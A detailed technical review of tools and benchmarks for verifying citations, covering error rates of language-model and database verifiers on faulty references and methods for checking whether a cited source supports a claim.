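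*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) built this test from 2,526 BibTeX references, 1,036 sound and 1,490 faulty. Nearly all the sound ones come from five machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. The researchers made most of the faulty ones by altering real references, had language models invent others, and took 108 from documented real cases.

The test covers 14 kinds of fault. The table compares two verifiers on a development set of 1,119 references. One is OpenAI's GPT-5.1 working from memory, and the other is bibtex-updater, a program that looks up each reference in several databases and compares the details.

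| Fault | What is wrong | Caught by GPT-5.1 | Caught by bibtex-updater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated DOI | The DOI leads nowhere | 100% | 100% |
| Nonexistent venue | The conference or journal is invented | 100% | 44% |
| Placeholder authors | Names such as "John Doe" | 100% | 100% |
| Future date | The year has not come yet | 100% | 100% |
| Chimeric title | Real authors, invented title | 89% | 100% |
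| Wrong venue | A real paper at the wrong conference | 85% | 45% |
| Swapped authors | A real title with another paper's authors | 45% | 99% |
| Preprint as published | A preprint with a venue it never appeared in | 74% | 68% |
| Hybrid fabrication | A working DOI with invented title and authors | 100% | 100% |
| Near-miss title | A real title with a word or two changed | 58% | 88% |
| Plausible fabrication | Everything is invented | 93% | 100% |
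| Merged citation | Details from two or three real papers | – | – |
| Partial author list | Middle authors are missing | – | – |
| Version mismatch | A preprint with the wrong venue and year | – | – |

The last three are stress tests for which the researchers found no documented case, and their comparison of these two verifiers leaves them out.

The program's 99% detection rate for swapped authors is too optimistic for real drafts. Kim and colleagues also ran it on 341 journal references from the ChatGPT reviews that Walters and Wilder had checked by hand. It caught all 139 invented works but only 3 of the 12 real works with wrong authors, and GPT-5.1 did no better. Twelve cases is a small sample, but a verifier that caught 99% of these errors would almost never miss nine of them. Missing wrong authors is a serious weakness when checking references written from memory, where wrong co-authors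 are common.

### How often each verifier is wrong

On the development set, Kim and colleagues tested a plain DOI lookup, twelve models without tools, models allowed up to five lookups per reference, and a two-stage cascade.

| Verifier | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup | 21.8% | 4.3% |
| **Models without tools** | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0% | 10.0% |
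| Llama 4 Maverick | 61.4% | 14.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| Mistral Large | 71.6% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 86.0% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.0% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 62.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% |
| **Models with tools** | | |
| GPT-5.1 with three databases | 96.7% | 47.8% |
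| GPT-5.1 with bibtex-updater | 98.0% | 47.0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 with bibtex-updater | 99.0% | 43.1% |
| **Designed alongside the test** | | |
| bibtex-updater alone | 82.0% | 5.1% |
| Cascade with Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% |

These rates vary with the test date and the prompt. With the same prompt and model name, Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7.2% of the sound references in May 2026 and 15.4% in September. Rewording the prompt moved one model's false-positive rate by 37 percentage points. The models' ranking changed much less, so the table is better for choosing a verifier than for predicting its error rate.

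A vote among several models did worse than Opus 4.7 alone on both detection and false positives. When at least seven of the twelve models had to agree on a flag, detection was 77.9% and the false-positive rate was 19.1%.

In the cascade, bibtex-updater first checks every reference and classifies the clear cases, which were 882 of the 1,119. The other 237 went to Sonnet 4.6, which could make up to five lookups for each. Sonnet flagged 151, accepted 2 and left 84 undecided. The scoring counted those 84 as flags.

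The published rates imply that all 84 undecided references were faulty, because flagging them added no false alarms. This is partly because the researchers accepted a sound reference only after finding its title in at least two databases, so the test contains no sound reference that is missing from all of them. In a real draft, a sound reference to an old book or a local report could easily be undecided, and the same rule would flag it.

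Kim and colleagues also designed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark, so they call the results for both bibtex-updater and the cascade an upper bound. On a separate set of 831 references, the cascade's false-positive rate rose to 5.8%, while its detection rate stayed the same. On a set whose sound references came from biomedicine, the false-positive rate rose to 18.9%, and the cascade caught 97.5% of the faults. The biomedical figures are probably the better guide for fields outside machine learning.

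Results also depend on how the program and the model are combined. In another arrangement, GPT-5.1 received the program's findings on every reference and made the final decision. It caught 84.3% of the faults with 14.4% false alarms, whereas a cascade with GPT-5.1 as its second stage caught 97.4% with 3.9% false alarms. The model often overruled the program when the program was right. For example, it flagged only 48% of the swapped author lists, while the program alone had caught 99%. The cascade avoids this because the model receives only the cases that the program has not already decided.

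### What share of the flags are real

A verifier's precision, the share of its flags that are right, depends on the base rate as well as on its own error rates:

precision = p × DR ÷ (p × DR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Here p is the base rate, DR the detection rate and FPR the false-positive rate. The numerator is the share of all references that are faulty and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are sound but that the verifier flags by mistake.

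At a base rate of 2%, 1,000 references would include 20 faulty ones and 980 sound ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro would flag about 10 of the faulty references and 49 of the sound ones, so about 16% of its flags would be correct. The cascade would flag nearly all 20 faulty references and 36 sound ones, for a precision of about 35%. Gemini has the highest precision of the independent verifiers at this base rate, even though it misses more than half of the faulty references. DeepSeek-V3.2 catches 91% of them, but fewer than 3% of its flags are correct.

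At a base rate of 20%, an illustrative figure for references from a model's memory, the same two verifiers look much better. About 70% of Gemini's flags and 87% of the cascade's would be real. But with more faults in the list, more also slip through:

share of passed references that are faulty = p × (1 − DR) ÷ (p × (1 − DR) + (1 − p) × (1 − FPR))

Of 1,000 references, 200 are now faulty. Gemini passes 865 references, including 105 faulty ones, so about 12% of the references it passes are faulty. The cascade passes 772, including 2 faulty ones, or about 0.3%.

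| Base rate | Gemini 2.5 Pro: flags that are real | Gemini 2.5 Pro: passed references that are faulty | Cascade: flags that are real | Cascade: passed references that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3% | 0.2% | 7% | under 0.01% |
| 2% | 16% | 1.1% | 35% | 0.02% |
| 20% | 70% | 12% | 87% | 0.3% |
| 35% | 84% | 23% | 94% | 0.6% |

The base rate has to cover the same kinds of faults as the detection rate. In finished papers, roughly 0.3% of references are fabricated, but these verifiers also flag wrong venues and missing authors, which are more common. Kim and colleagues use 2% as a realistic rate for conference papers and acknowledge that the evidence for it is loose.

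False alarms are the main problem when someone screens finished papers. Among papers with 40 references, all sound, the cascade would flag at least one reference in 78% of papers and Gemini in 87%, assuming each verifier's mistakes are independent. If 2% of references are faulty, the cascade's precision (the share of its flags that are correct) is 35%, but it falls to under 10% at the cascade's biomedical false-alarm rate of 18.9%.

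Misses matter more when a model is drafting from memory. Gemini's misses outnumber its false alarms once the base rate exceeds about 9%. The cascade still produces more false alarms than misses at a 20% base rate (30 against 2 in 1,000 references), but a drafter can usually clear a false alarm by opening the paper, whereas a bad reference that passes may never be checked again. It therefore makes sense to accept more false alarms at this stage in exchange for a higher detection rate.

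### When one database has no record

Giving a model access to databases increased its false alarms in this test. In the May runs, Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 12.7% of the sound references from memory and 43.1% when it could call bibtex-updater. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 41.1% to 47.8% with access to Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv. Kim and colleagues found that a model with lookups tends to flag a reference as soon as one lookup returns no match. Every database lacks some real papers, so a model that does this will flag more sound references as it consults more databases.

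To isolate the effect of the rule, the researchers replaced the model with a program. It searched the same three databases for every title, then applied three rules to the same results.

| Flag the reference if | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| any database has no match | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| fewer than half have a match | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| none of the three has a match | 25.1% | 4.9% |

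Flagging a reference only when all three databases lack the paper cuts false alarms by a factor of about 15. It also loses most of the detections, because a real paper cited with the wrong authors or venue still has a title that is in the databases. A good rule therefore flags a reference if every database lacks the paper or if a record contradicts the reference. If only one database lacks the paper, a person should check the reference.

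The rule does more harm when the databases cover the cited works poorly. GPT-5.1 with bibtex-updater had a false-positive rate of 47.0% on the conference papers, compared with 4.5% on the ChatGPT references, where the sound ones were all journal articles.

A verifier can also mistake a failed database lookup for a missing paper. In one run of bibtex-updater, 53.7% of the references had at least one lookup that never finished. With access keys and a slower request rate, the share fell to 10.0%. A verifier needs to report "no record" and "lookup failed" separately, or every outage will produce false alarms.

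References to badly indexed work get more of these false alarms. Averaged over 18 verifiers, the false-positive rate was 44% for papers from the ICML conference and 9% for those from the CVPR conference. None of the sound ICML references had a DOI, while all the sound CVPR references did. A high rate of flags in a reference list may therefore reflect where the cited papers appeared more than how carefully the author worked.

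### Papers newer than the model

A model working from memory can't recognise a paper that came out after its training data ended, and many models treat unfamiliar papers as invented. Kim and colleagues repeated the test with 300 sound references from 2024 and 2025 and 148 faulty ones. GPT-5.1's false-positive rate rose from 41% to 76%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 15% to 76%. Eight of the twelve models wrongly flagged more than half of the sound references. Gemini 2.5 Pro's false-positive rate rose from 5% to 25%. If 2% of references are faulty, that lowers the share of its flags that are correct from 16% to about 5%.

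Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 held steady at 12% and 7%. Their training data was among the most recent of the models tested, so they may have seen many of the papers. To test this, the researchers gave each model the titles and years of 150 real papers and asked for the authors and venues. Opus 4.7 accepted 84% of the papers it could not recall, so memory explains only part of its result. But a model that accepts an unknown paper is judging whether the reference looks plausible, and invented references usually do. Opus 4.7 missed 28% of the faulty references in the recent set.

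Sonnet wrongly flagged 96% of biomedical references from 2026, and Opus wrongly flagged 95%. For 89% of all the models' false alarms on those references, the stated reason was the date, for example that 2026 was in the future. Fifteen of the 18 verifiers run on 35 real preprints from February 2026 flagged every one.

The researchers also tried telling the models in the prompt that their knowledge has a cutoff and that they should answer "uncertain" if in doubt. GPT-5.1 then declined to judge 94% of the recent references, but also 53% of the older ones. Sonnet 4.6 declined to judge 49% of the recent references and 9% of the older ones. Its false-positive rate on the recent references it did judge fell from 18.6% to 9.7%, but about half of the recent references still needed another check. A flag from a model without search is almost useless for a draft that cites work from the past year.

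### Does a wrong venue make a reference hallucinated?

Researchers and conferences disagree about which citation faults count as hallucinations. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), an audit of 741,656 citations at six language-technology conferences, uses "hallucinated" only for references that match no existing work. Its researchers checked each suspected case by hand and treat their count as a lower bound. Denny and colleagues also count references to real works if some details are verifiably invented, but not references that merely leave out authors or the venue. Shi and colleagues also count references that leave out authors.

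Conferences also define hallucinated references differently. Kim and colleagues report that under ICML's 2026 instructions, a reference is hallucinated only if nobody can find a document with a similar title. The instructions exclude a wrong venue, a swapped author list and a few missing authors. ICLR included "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information" when it screened submissions in 2026, and ACL listed hallucinated references as grounds for rejection without defining them. A real paper listed without two of its authors would therefore count as hallucinated for Shi and colleagues, but not for Denny and colleagues or ICML. At ICLR, it would depend on what counts as egregious.

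The choice of definition changes which verifier scores best. Kim and colleagues selected four faults in which the cited work exists: wrong venue, preprint cited as published, partial author list and version mismatch. They then rescored the verifiers on the separate set of 831 references using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and about 0 for guessing.

| How the four faults count | Cascade | bibtex-updater | Sonnet 4.6 without tools |
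|---|---|---|---|
| As hallucinated | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Left out of the test | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| As sound, so that a flag is a false alarm | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

The cascade leads by a wide margin in the first two rows and is just behind bibtex-updater in the third. It flagged 99% of the references with these four faults, compared with 60% for bibtex-updater. Those flags count in its favour under the broad definition but against it under the narrow one. Of the 20 verifier setups tested, 16 changed rank between the first row and the third.

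A definition as narrow as ICML's would probably change the scores even more. Kim and colleagues say that the other ten faults concern works that do not exist, but they made most references with swapped authors, a future date or an invented venue by changing one detail of a real paper. By their construction rules, only chimeric titles, hybrid fabrications and plausible fabrications lack a real title, and these make up about a quarter of the faulty references in the development set. In most of the rest, a reader could find the cited paper by its title.

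The dispute matters little to a drafter, because corrupted and fabricated references both need fixing, but the difference is decisive for a conference that may reject a paper. Kim and colleagues advise against using any verifier to reject papers automatically or to look for misconduct, because a flag shows only that a reference's details did not match the databases. If a verifier reports the specific fault, as bibtex-updater does with labels such as "venue mismatch" and "not found", drafters and conferences can each apply their own definition.

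## Checking that the source supports the claim

Once a lookup has confirmed a reference, the checker has to compare the text of the work with the draft. This support check takes six steps:

1. Isolate the part of the sentence that this citation should support.
2. Split it into separate propositions, or join the pieces of a proposition that runs over several sentences.
3. Find the evidence passage in the full text.
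4. Match the passage to the source word for word.
5. Compare the scope, strength, numbers and direction of the claim with those of the passage.
6. Give a verdict and attach the passage.

Claim-Normalized Citation Verification (CNCV), a system by He and colleagues, automates these steps, with particular emphasis on preparing the claim. SemanticCite, by Haan, and RefVerifier, by Mocan and colleagues, are useful comparisons.

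An invented sentence about hospital handovers, in which one shift passes its patients on to the next, shows what each step does:

> Staff shortages make handovers riskier, but a written checklist cut missed test results by 30% and shortened patients' stays (Okafor and Lind, 2021), so every hospital should use one.

The cited paper is also made up. Three of its sentences matter here:

- "We assigned 24 wards at random to the checklist or to the usual handover."
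- "Nurses missed 7 test results per 100 handovers with the checklist and 10 per 100 without it."
- "Among patients over 75, stays were 0.8 days shorter with the checklist, but younger patients showed no clear difference."

### What the citation has to support

CNCV has OpenAI's GPT-5 mini rewrite the claim in three steps, which run in a fixed order because each uses the previous step's output.

Scope delimitation keeps only the words the citation covers. By default, these are the clause or clauses just before the citation, plus any earlier text needed to understand them. In the example, this leaves "a written checklist cut missed test results by 30% and shortened patients' stays". It excludes the remark about staff shortages and the advice to hospitals, because Okafor and Lind don't have to support them. The checker should still list the remark about shortages as uncited, since it is a factual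 claim.

Perspective alignment rewrites the sentence to begin with "The study" as its subject. He and colleagues noticed that models sometimes failed to connect a phrase such as "Boyd and Ellison (2007) report that" with the paper they had been given, and marked faithful claims as errors.

Proposition consolidation joins all the propositions a citation covers into one sentence with "and", so that the model doesn't evaluate one and skip another. The example becomes "The study found that a written checklist cut missed test results by 30% and that it shortened patients' stays."

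These rewrites can hide errors, because scope delimitation also removes generalizations that the citing author has added, and the check should catch unjustified ones. If the cited clause read "shortened stays in every hospital", cutting the last three words would hide the overstatement. *FactReview* (2026), which describes a system for reviewing papers, handles this case better by prompting the model to preserve the conditions that determine a claim's scope. A checker can safely cut whole clauses that the citation doesn't cover, but should leave the rest unchanged.

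SemanticCite removes the authors from the claim. In Haan's example, a report that Smith and colleagues "found" a 30% drop in cardiovascular risk from exercise becomes a plain statement that exercise has this effect. This works for "found", but if the draft had said "suggested", the same rewrite would remove a hedge and make the claim stronger. RefVerifier looks for hedges in the draft and relaxes its criteria for cautious claims.

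The prompt in *FactReview* also includes a rule for the second step, to split statements whose parts need different evidence and merge statements that repeat a claim. The handover sentence needs splitting because its claims about missed test results and patients' stays depend on different passages. Splitting is compatible with CNCV's single sentence if the checker searches with the whole sentence and then judges each proposition separately.

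A sentence with several citations needs to be divided further. If it cites one source for one system's accuracy and another for a second system's speed, RefVerifier matches each citation to only the part of the sentence it is cited for. In a test on eight manuscripts, it did this correctly 86% of the time. SemanticCite judges each source separately against the whole claim, so it may rate both citations "partially supported".

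### Finding the passage and matching it back

CNCV splits the cited paper into sentences and gives them all to GPT-5 mini with the rewritten claim. The model returns up to ten sentences that support the claim or bear on it. When people chose the evidence, they picked an average of about seven sentences per claim, so a single matching sentence is often not enough. In the example, a search for "30%" would find nothing, because the paper gives only the rates of 7 and 10 per 100. The sentence on random assignment would also be easy to miss, since it mentions neither test results nor patients' stays.

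Finding the supporting passage is much harder in a full paper than in an abstract. In tests by Mocan and colleagues, the passage that human annotators had marked was among RefVerifier's first three results for 98% of claims when the tool searched abstracts, but only 68% when it searched full papers. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims in peer reviews, examined 150 errors that verifiers had made on claims the papers did support. In 91.3% of them, the verifier had been too strict or the search had missed the passage. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that support is missing, and the checker should search again in different words before concluding that it is.

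The evidence may also be outside the running text, in tables, figures or supplementary files. In *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications*, Sarol, Ming and colleagues (2024) left out citations with such evidence and noted that they are fairly common. A program that extracts only sentences will miss this evidence.

The next step is to check that the passage appears in the source, because a model can invent its evidence. In one case, *Is this Citation on Point?* took a legal brief that quoted a court on reading statements in context, and changed the cited page to one about competition between Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and justified this with a sentence that wasn't on the page. For about two thirds of the wrong page numbers it accepted, GPT-5 claimed that the page expressly stated something that wasn't there. A text search of the page would expose these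 errors immediately.

CNCV tries three kinds of match in turn:

1. The model's text is identical to a sentence in the source, apart from small differences in form.
2. The model's text is part of a source sentence, or contains one.
3. The model's text shares enough of its content words with one source sentence, and fits it better than any other.

He and colleagues discard the text if all three fail, which happened for fewer than 0.1% of the returned sentences. Otherwise, the system keeps the source's sentence instead of the model's version.

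Suppose the model returns "Among patients over 75, stays were 0.8 days shorter with the checklist". The second kind of match finds the full sentence, including the part about younger patients that the model left out. The third kind helps find a paraphrased sentence, but it is too tolerant for checking a quotation in the draft, because a sentence with one wrong number could still match.

### Comparing the two and giving a verdict

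A model that compares the claim with the passage should rely only on the text it was given. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a citation checker with this instruction, meant to limit the influence of the model's prior beliefs about the cited paper. *DeepSciVerify* gives its model a passage and the abstract, and tells it not to let the abstract override the passage.

For the handover sentence, the comparison looks like this:

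| | Missed test results | Patients' stays |
|---|---|---|
| Claim in the draft | A checklist cut them by 30% | A checklist shortened them |
| Evidence passage | "Nurses missed 7 test results per 100 handovers with the checklist and 10 per 100 without it." | "Among patients over 75, stays were 0.8 days shorter with the checklist, but younger patients showed no clear difference." |
| Scope | The same | The draft leaves out the age limit |
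| Strength | Random assignment justifies "cut" | Random assignment justifies "shortened", but only for patients over 75 |
| Numbers | 7 instead of 10 is 30% fewer | The draft gives none |
| Direction | Fewer in both | Shorter in both |
| Verdict | Supported | Partially supported |

The verdict for the whole claim-citation pair is "partially supported" because stays were shorter only for patients over 75. The record should include that reason, both passages, and the sentence on random assignment.

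He and colleagues would give the same verdict. Their annotators used six labels:

| Label | Meaning | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | The paper is on a different topic | Major error |
| Peripheral | The topic is related, but the paper never discusses the proposition | Major error |
| Misreported | The paper discusses the proposition, but the draft gets a value or an interpretation wrong | Major error |
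| Contradicted | The paper states the opposite | Major error |
| Partially supported | The paper clearly supports at least one proposition, but the claim goes beyond it in scope or strength | Minor error |
| Accurate | The claim matches the paper in both scope and strength | No error |

If several labels fit a citation, the one nearest the top applies. If the draft had given 40% instead of 30%, the whole citation would be labeled "misreported", a major error, and the label wouldn't show that the claim about patients' stays was also too broad. To repair the sentence, a drafter needs a verdict on each claim in it.

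SemanticCite has four verdicts: supported, partially supported, unsupported and uncertain. Haan's example of "uncertain" is a claim that vitamin D supplements prevent all cases of osteoporosis, cited to a source in which the effect depends on age, dose and initial deficiency. But that source is clear enough to show that "all cases" is wrong, so the checker could reach a verdict. "Uncertain" is better kept for ambiguous text, and "not checkable" for text the checker couldn't read.

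"Partially supported" needs a stated reason because it can cover very different faults. In Jeong's audit of biomedical citations, the judge gave a partial verdict to 28.1% of the citations it could evaluate. Jeong rechecked 25 of these under a stricter rule, which counted evidence as no support if it was tangential, concerned the wrong population or pointed in the wrong direction, and ten failed. The sample is small, but it shows that a claim the source contradicts can get the same label as one that only needs an extra word.

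### How much CNCV improves the verdicts

To test CNCV, He and colleagues collected 1,444 citations from 957 pairs of citing and cited articles in information and library science. Three experts rewrote the claims, chose the evidence and assigned the labels. Their agreement on the six labels had a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

This is close to the average of 0.73 that Baethge and Jergas report for seven medical audits. It is much higher than the label agreement in Sarol and colleagues' biomedical data, which reached only 0.31 in the second round. Their annotators were students choosing among eight labels, and the studies used different versions of kappa. Still, the gap shows that people often disagree about whether a source supports a claim, which limits how well any verifier can score.

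He and colleagues tested 18 models on 144 of the citations. Nine were encoders, smaller models that read text and assign a label, and the researchers had trained these on 1,154 of the other citations. The other nine were generative models, which got instructions but no examples. Each model had to label citations "accurate", "minor error" or "major error". The main score, macro F1, is the average of the F1 scores for the three verdicts, so each type of error counts as much as accurate citations, which were far more common.

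| Model | Without rewriting | With rewriting | With human-prepared claims and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoders, average | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Generative models, average | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Longformer-large, the best encoder | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

He et al. report average F1 gains of 12% for encoders and 10% for generative models. These are percentage points (a rise from 0.44 to 0.56, for example), and the relative gains are about 27% and 21%. The comparison slightly favours CNCV, because it uses each model's best result and there were more settings with rewriting than without. But evidence found with the rewritten claim gave the best automated result for all 18 models, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance.

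The average score of 0.56 is too low for a verifier to work without human review. Using human-prepared claims and evidence hardly raised it, so for most of these models, much of the remaining error lies in judging whether the evidence supports the claim. GPT-5 mini did better, but it had also rewritten the claims and chosen the evidence, which may have given it an advantage as a judge.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to other fields. All the articles come from information and library science, and the researchers started with the most cited papers. Medical claims, with their doses, subgroups and risk figures, could be harder or easier to check. The researchers also tested the three rewriting steps only together, so the results don't show how much each one contributes.

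### Why the evidence mattered more than the wording

He and colleagues gave every model 18 combinations of three versions of the claim and six kinds of evidence. This let them compare the effect of a better claim with the effect of better evidence. For the encoders, the average scores were:

| What changed | Version | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Original wording | 0.45 |
| Claim | Rewritten by GPT-5 mini | 0.47 |
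| Claim | Rewritten by people | 0.50 |
| Evidence | Keyword search with the original claim | 0.43 |
| Evidence | Keyword search with the rewritten claim | 0.43 |
| Evidence | GPT-5 mini search with the original claim | 0.44 |
| Evidence | Abstract only | 0.44 |
| Evidence | GPT-5 mini search with the rewritten claim | 0.55 |
| Evidence | Chosen by people | 0.55 |

Better evidence raised the score by about 0.13, while better wording raised it by at most 0.05. In the statistical analysis, the effect of evidence was 3.7 times that of wording in encoders and about 11 times in generative models.

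Rewriting a claim probably helps mainly by making it a better search query. A capable model can often work out what a badly written claim means, but it can't confirm the claim from a passage it never received. Searching with the original claims, GPT-5 mini found 50% of the sentences that people had chosen, compared with 64% using the rewritten claims.

The verdicts improved unevenly as the search got better. Finding 50% of the human-chosen sentences instead of 38% made no clear difference, but finding 64% gave verdicts as good as those from human-chosen evidence. He and colleagues suggest that evidence helps only once it is complete enough, but four search methods are too few to locate such a threshold, which may also differ between fields.

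This is a reason for anyone building or buying a checker to put effort into the search before refining the claim. The search already accounts for most of the cost. A CNCV check costs about 1.2 US cents per citation, and about 1 cent of that pays for the model to read the full paper. Checking a draft with 80 claim-citation pairs would cost about a dollar.

### RefVerifier, stage by stage

RefVerifier has to find the citations in a manuscript before it can check them. Mocan and colleagues tested each stage separately, which shows where the errors arise.

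| Stage | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find the sentences with citations | 300 paragraphs from a public dataset | F1 of 0.99 |
| Find the citations in PDF files | Ten manuscripts | 93% found |
| Obtain the full text | 992 references | 57.6% obtained |
| Find the evidence in a full paper | 65 claims with marked passages | 68% found |
| Give a verdict on evidence marked by people | Four public datasets | 66% to 91% correct |
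| Give a verdict in a complete run | 145 pairs from eight manuscripts | 71% correct |

The tool's verdicts were correct for 73 of 100 citations when it received passages from the dataset, and for 64 of the same 100 when it received the top three passages from an automated search.

The researchers got the range of 66% to 91% by counting "partially supported", a verdict that the public datasets don't have, as "supported". If it counts as "not enough information" instead, the range falls to 32% to 65%. The tool also overuses this verdict. For 25 of 118 claims in the complete runs, it returned "partially supported" where the annotator had chosen "supported". Some reviewers who tried the tool reported that small differences in terminology were enough to trigger the verdict.

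The 71% figure is tentative because it depends on one annotator. Most of the citations were also sound, so it is a poor measure of how many bad citations the tool would catch. The annotator judged the citations without seeing the tool's verdicts, but chose the evidence by revising the tool's suggestions. That may be why the tool appeared to find 91% of the evidence in these manuscripts, much more than in the independent dataset.

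SemanticCite's results are harder to interpret. Its best fine-tuned models gave the expected verdict for 66% of 112 test citations, with a macro F1 of about 0.50. But GPT-4.1 assigned those expected verdicts, so the test measures agreement with another model, not with human readers. Haan also reports a weighted accuracy of 84%, which gives partial credit for verdicts close to the expected one. On this scale, a program that always answered "partially supported" would score at least 67% on any set without "uncertain" cases.

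The system also judges each claim from only three passages of up to 512 characters. For the handover sentence, those passages could easily include both results but not the sentence on random assignment.

### Five common faults

The test claims in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) contain 19 kinds of planted fault, including wrong numbers, exaggeration and reversed causation. This table shows five of them, with invented examples. Each kind needs a different check.

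| Fault | Source | Draft |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation reported as cause | "Nurses who slept less reported more errors." | Lack of sleep causes nursing errors. |
| Subgroup result generalised | "In intensive care, the new monitors reduced false alarms by 40%." | The new monitors reduced false alarms by 40%. |
| Hedge dropped | "The training may reduce falls." | The training reduces falls. |
| Number from the wrong table | 12% of all patients returned within a month, but 21% of heart patients did | 21% of patients returned within a month. |
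| Background remark cited as a finding | "Noise is widely thought to slow recovery." (introduction) | A recent study found that noise slows recovery. |

To catch a correlation reported as a cause, the checker has to know the study's design. If Okafor and Lind had only compared wards that already used a checklist with wards that didn't, the same two figures would show that wards with a checklist missed fewer test results, but not that the checklist was the reason. One of RefVerifier's two search modes uses five-sentence passages for causal claims and three-sentence passages for most others. The longer passages give the model more context, but the paper may describe the study design several pages away.

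Words limiting a finding to a subgroup can also appear outside the cited passage, for example in a table's title or in the rules for who could take part in the study. Sarol and colleagues labelled 3.6% of 3,063 biomedical citations as oversimplified or overgeneralised, and 1.2% as misquoting a number. A checker who compares only the numbers would miss the oversimplified and overgeneralised citations, which were more common.

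When a draft drops a hedge, the topic and numbers still match the source, so the checker has to compare the verbs. *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unsupported statements in AI-written text, classes a change in certainty as a form of overgeneralization, because the claim still has some connection with the source. Authors sometimes state a result firmly in the abstract and qualify it in the discussion, so both are worth reading.

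Searching a source for a number won't catch one taken from the wrong table, because the number is in the source. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar problem in papers that AI agents wrote about their own experiments, using 256 hand-labelled numerical claims. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A test that only looked for the value accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers. The rate may differ for citations of published papers, but the remedy is still to check the table's title, row, column and unit along with the value.

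Alfaqeeh and colleagues also built a program that tests whether the words around a number identify the right result. People agreed with 78 of the 85 numbers it certified, but it certified only 23% of the claims they evaluated. Most of the claims it didn't certify could also be traced to the right source, so a number that fails such a test isn't necessarily wrong, but a person needs to check it.

A claim can match a paper's wording, scope and numbers but still be wrong to present a background remark as the paper's own finding. A sentence in the introduction, or one with its own citation, usually reports what other people found or believe. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* separates such source errors from errors of content. CNCV's six labels don't make this distinction, so a claim that faithfully repeats a background remark could count as "accurate". If the checker records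 which section the evidence passage came from, they can spot the problem without rereading the paper.

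## How far automated support verdicts can be trusted

CNCV, SemanticCite and RefVerifier all leave the final comparison of claim and passage to a language model. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, published by a PwC team in July 2026, tested how well eight models make this comparison. The team generated a long report on 25 topics, from beekeeping to black holes, and planted faults in about 60% of its cited claims. A program then extracted 624 claim-citation pairs.

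Each judge applied Onweller and colleagues' tests of relevance and factual support. For example, one planted claim calls the Taylor series a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook. The page is relevant because it covers Taylor series, but it defines them as infinite sums, so it doesn't support the claim.

| Judge | Relative cost | Relevance: F1 | Relevance: kappa | Support: F1 | Support: kappa | Support: detection rate | Support: false-positive rate |
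|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 98% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.8 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 90% | 19% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.1 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 95% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 86% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 90% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 98% | 45% |
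| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 97% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 97% | 32% |

F1 here measures how well a judge identifies the pairs that should pass. The last two columns follow arithmetically from the published scores. (The paper itself uses "false positive" for a bad citation that a judge accepts.)

The eight models' F1 scores on support have overlapping margins of error, so the test doesn't show which is best. But models with similar F1 scores make very different mistakes. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.4-mini score within 0.03 of each other, yet GPT-OSS-120B wrongly rejects 47% of the supported citations, compared with 18% for GPT-5.4-mini.

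Paying more for a model improves the verdicts little here. Opus 4.6 costs about 23 times as much as GPT-5-mini, detects two percentage points more of the unsupported citations and wrongly fails about as many sound ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite looks good enough for routine flagging. In a draft with 80 sound pairs and 20 unsupported ones, it would flag about 18 of the unsupported pairs and 15 of the sound ones. Opus would catch one more unsupported pair, but it would send 26 sound pairs to a person for review. None of the eight models is good enough to delete a claim without human review.

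### On topic and supported

The relevance question caused the most disagreement, because the judges were also prompted to check whether the page provides supporting information for the claim. A page on the right topic that contradicts the claim could therefore get either verdict. All eight judges marked fewer pages relevant (43% to 72%) than were labeled relevant (79%). F1 obscures this problem, because a program that marked every page relevant without reading it would score 0.88, higher than six of the eight judges, though its kappa would be zero.

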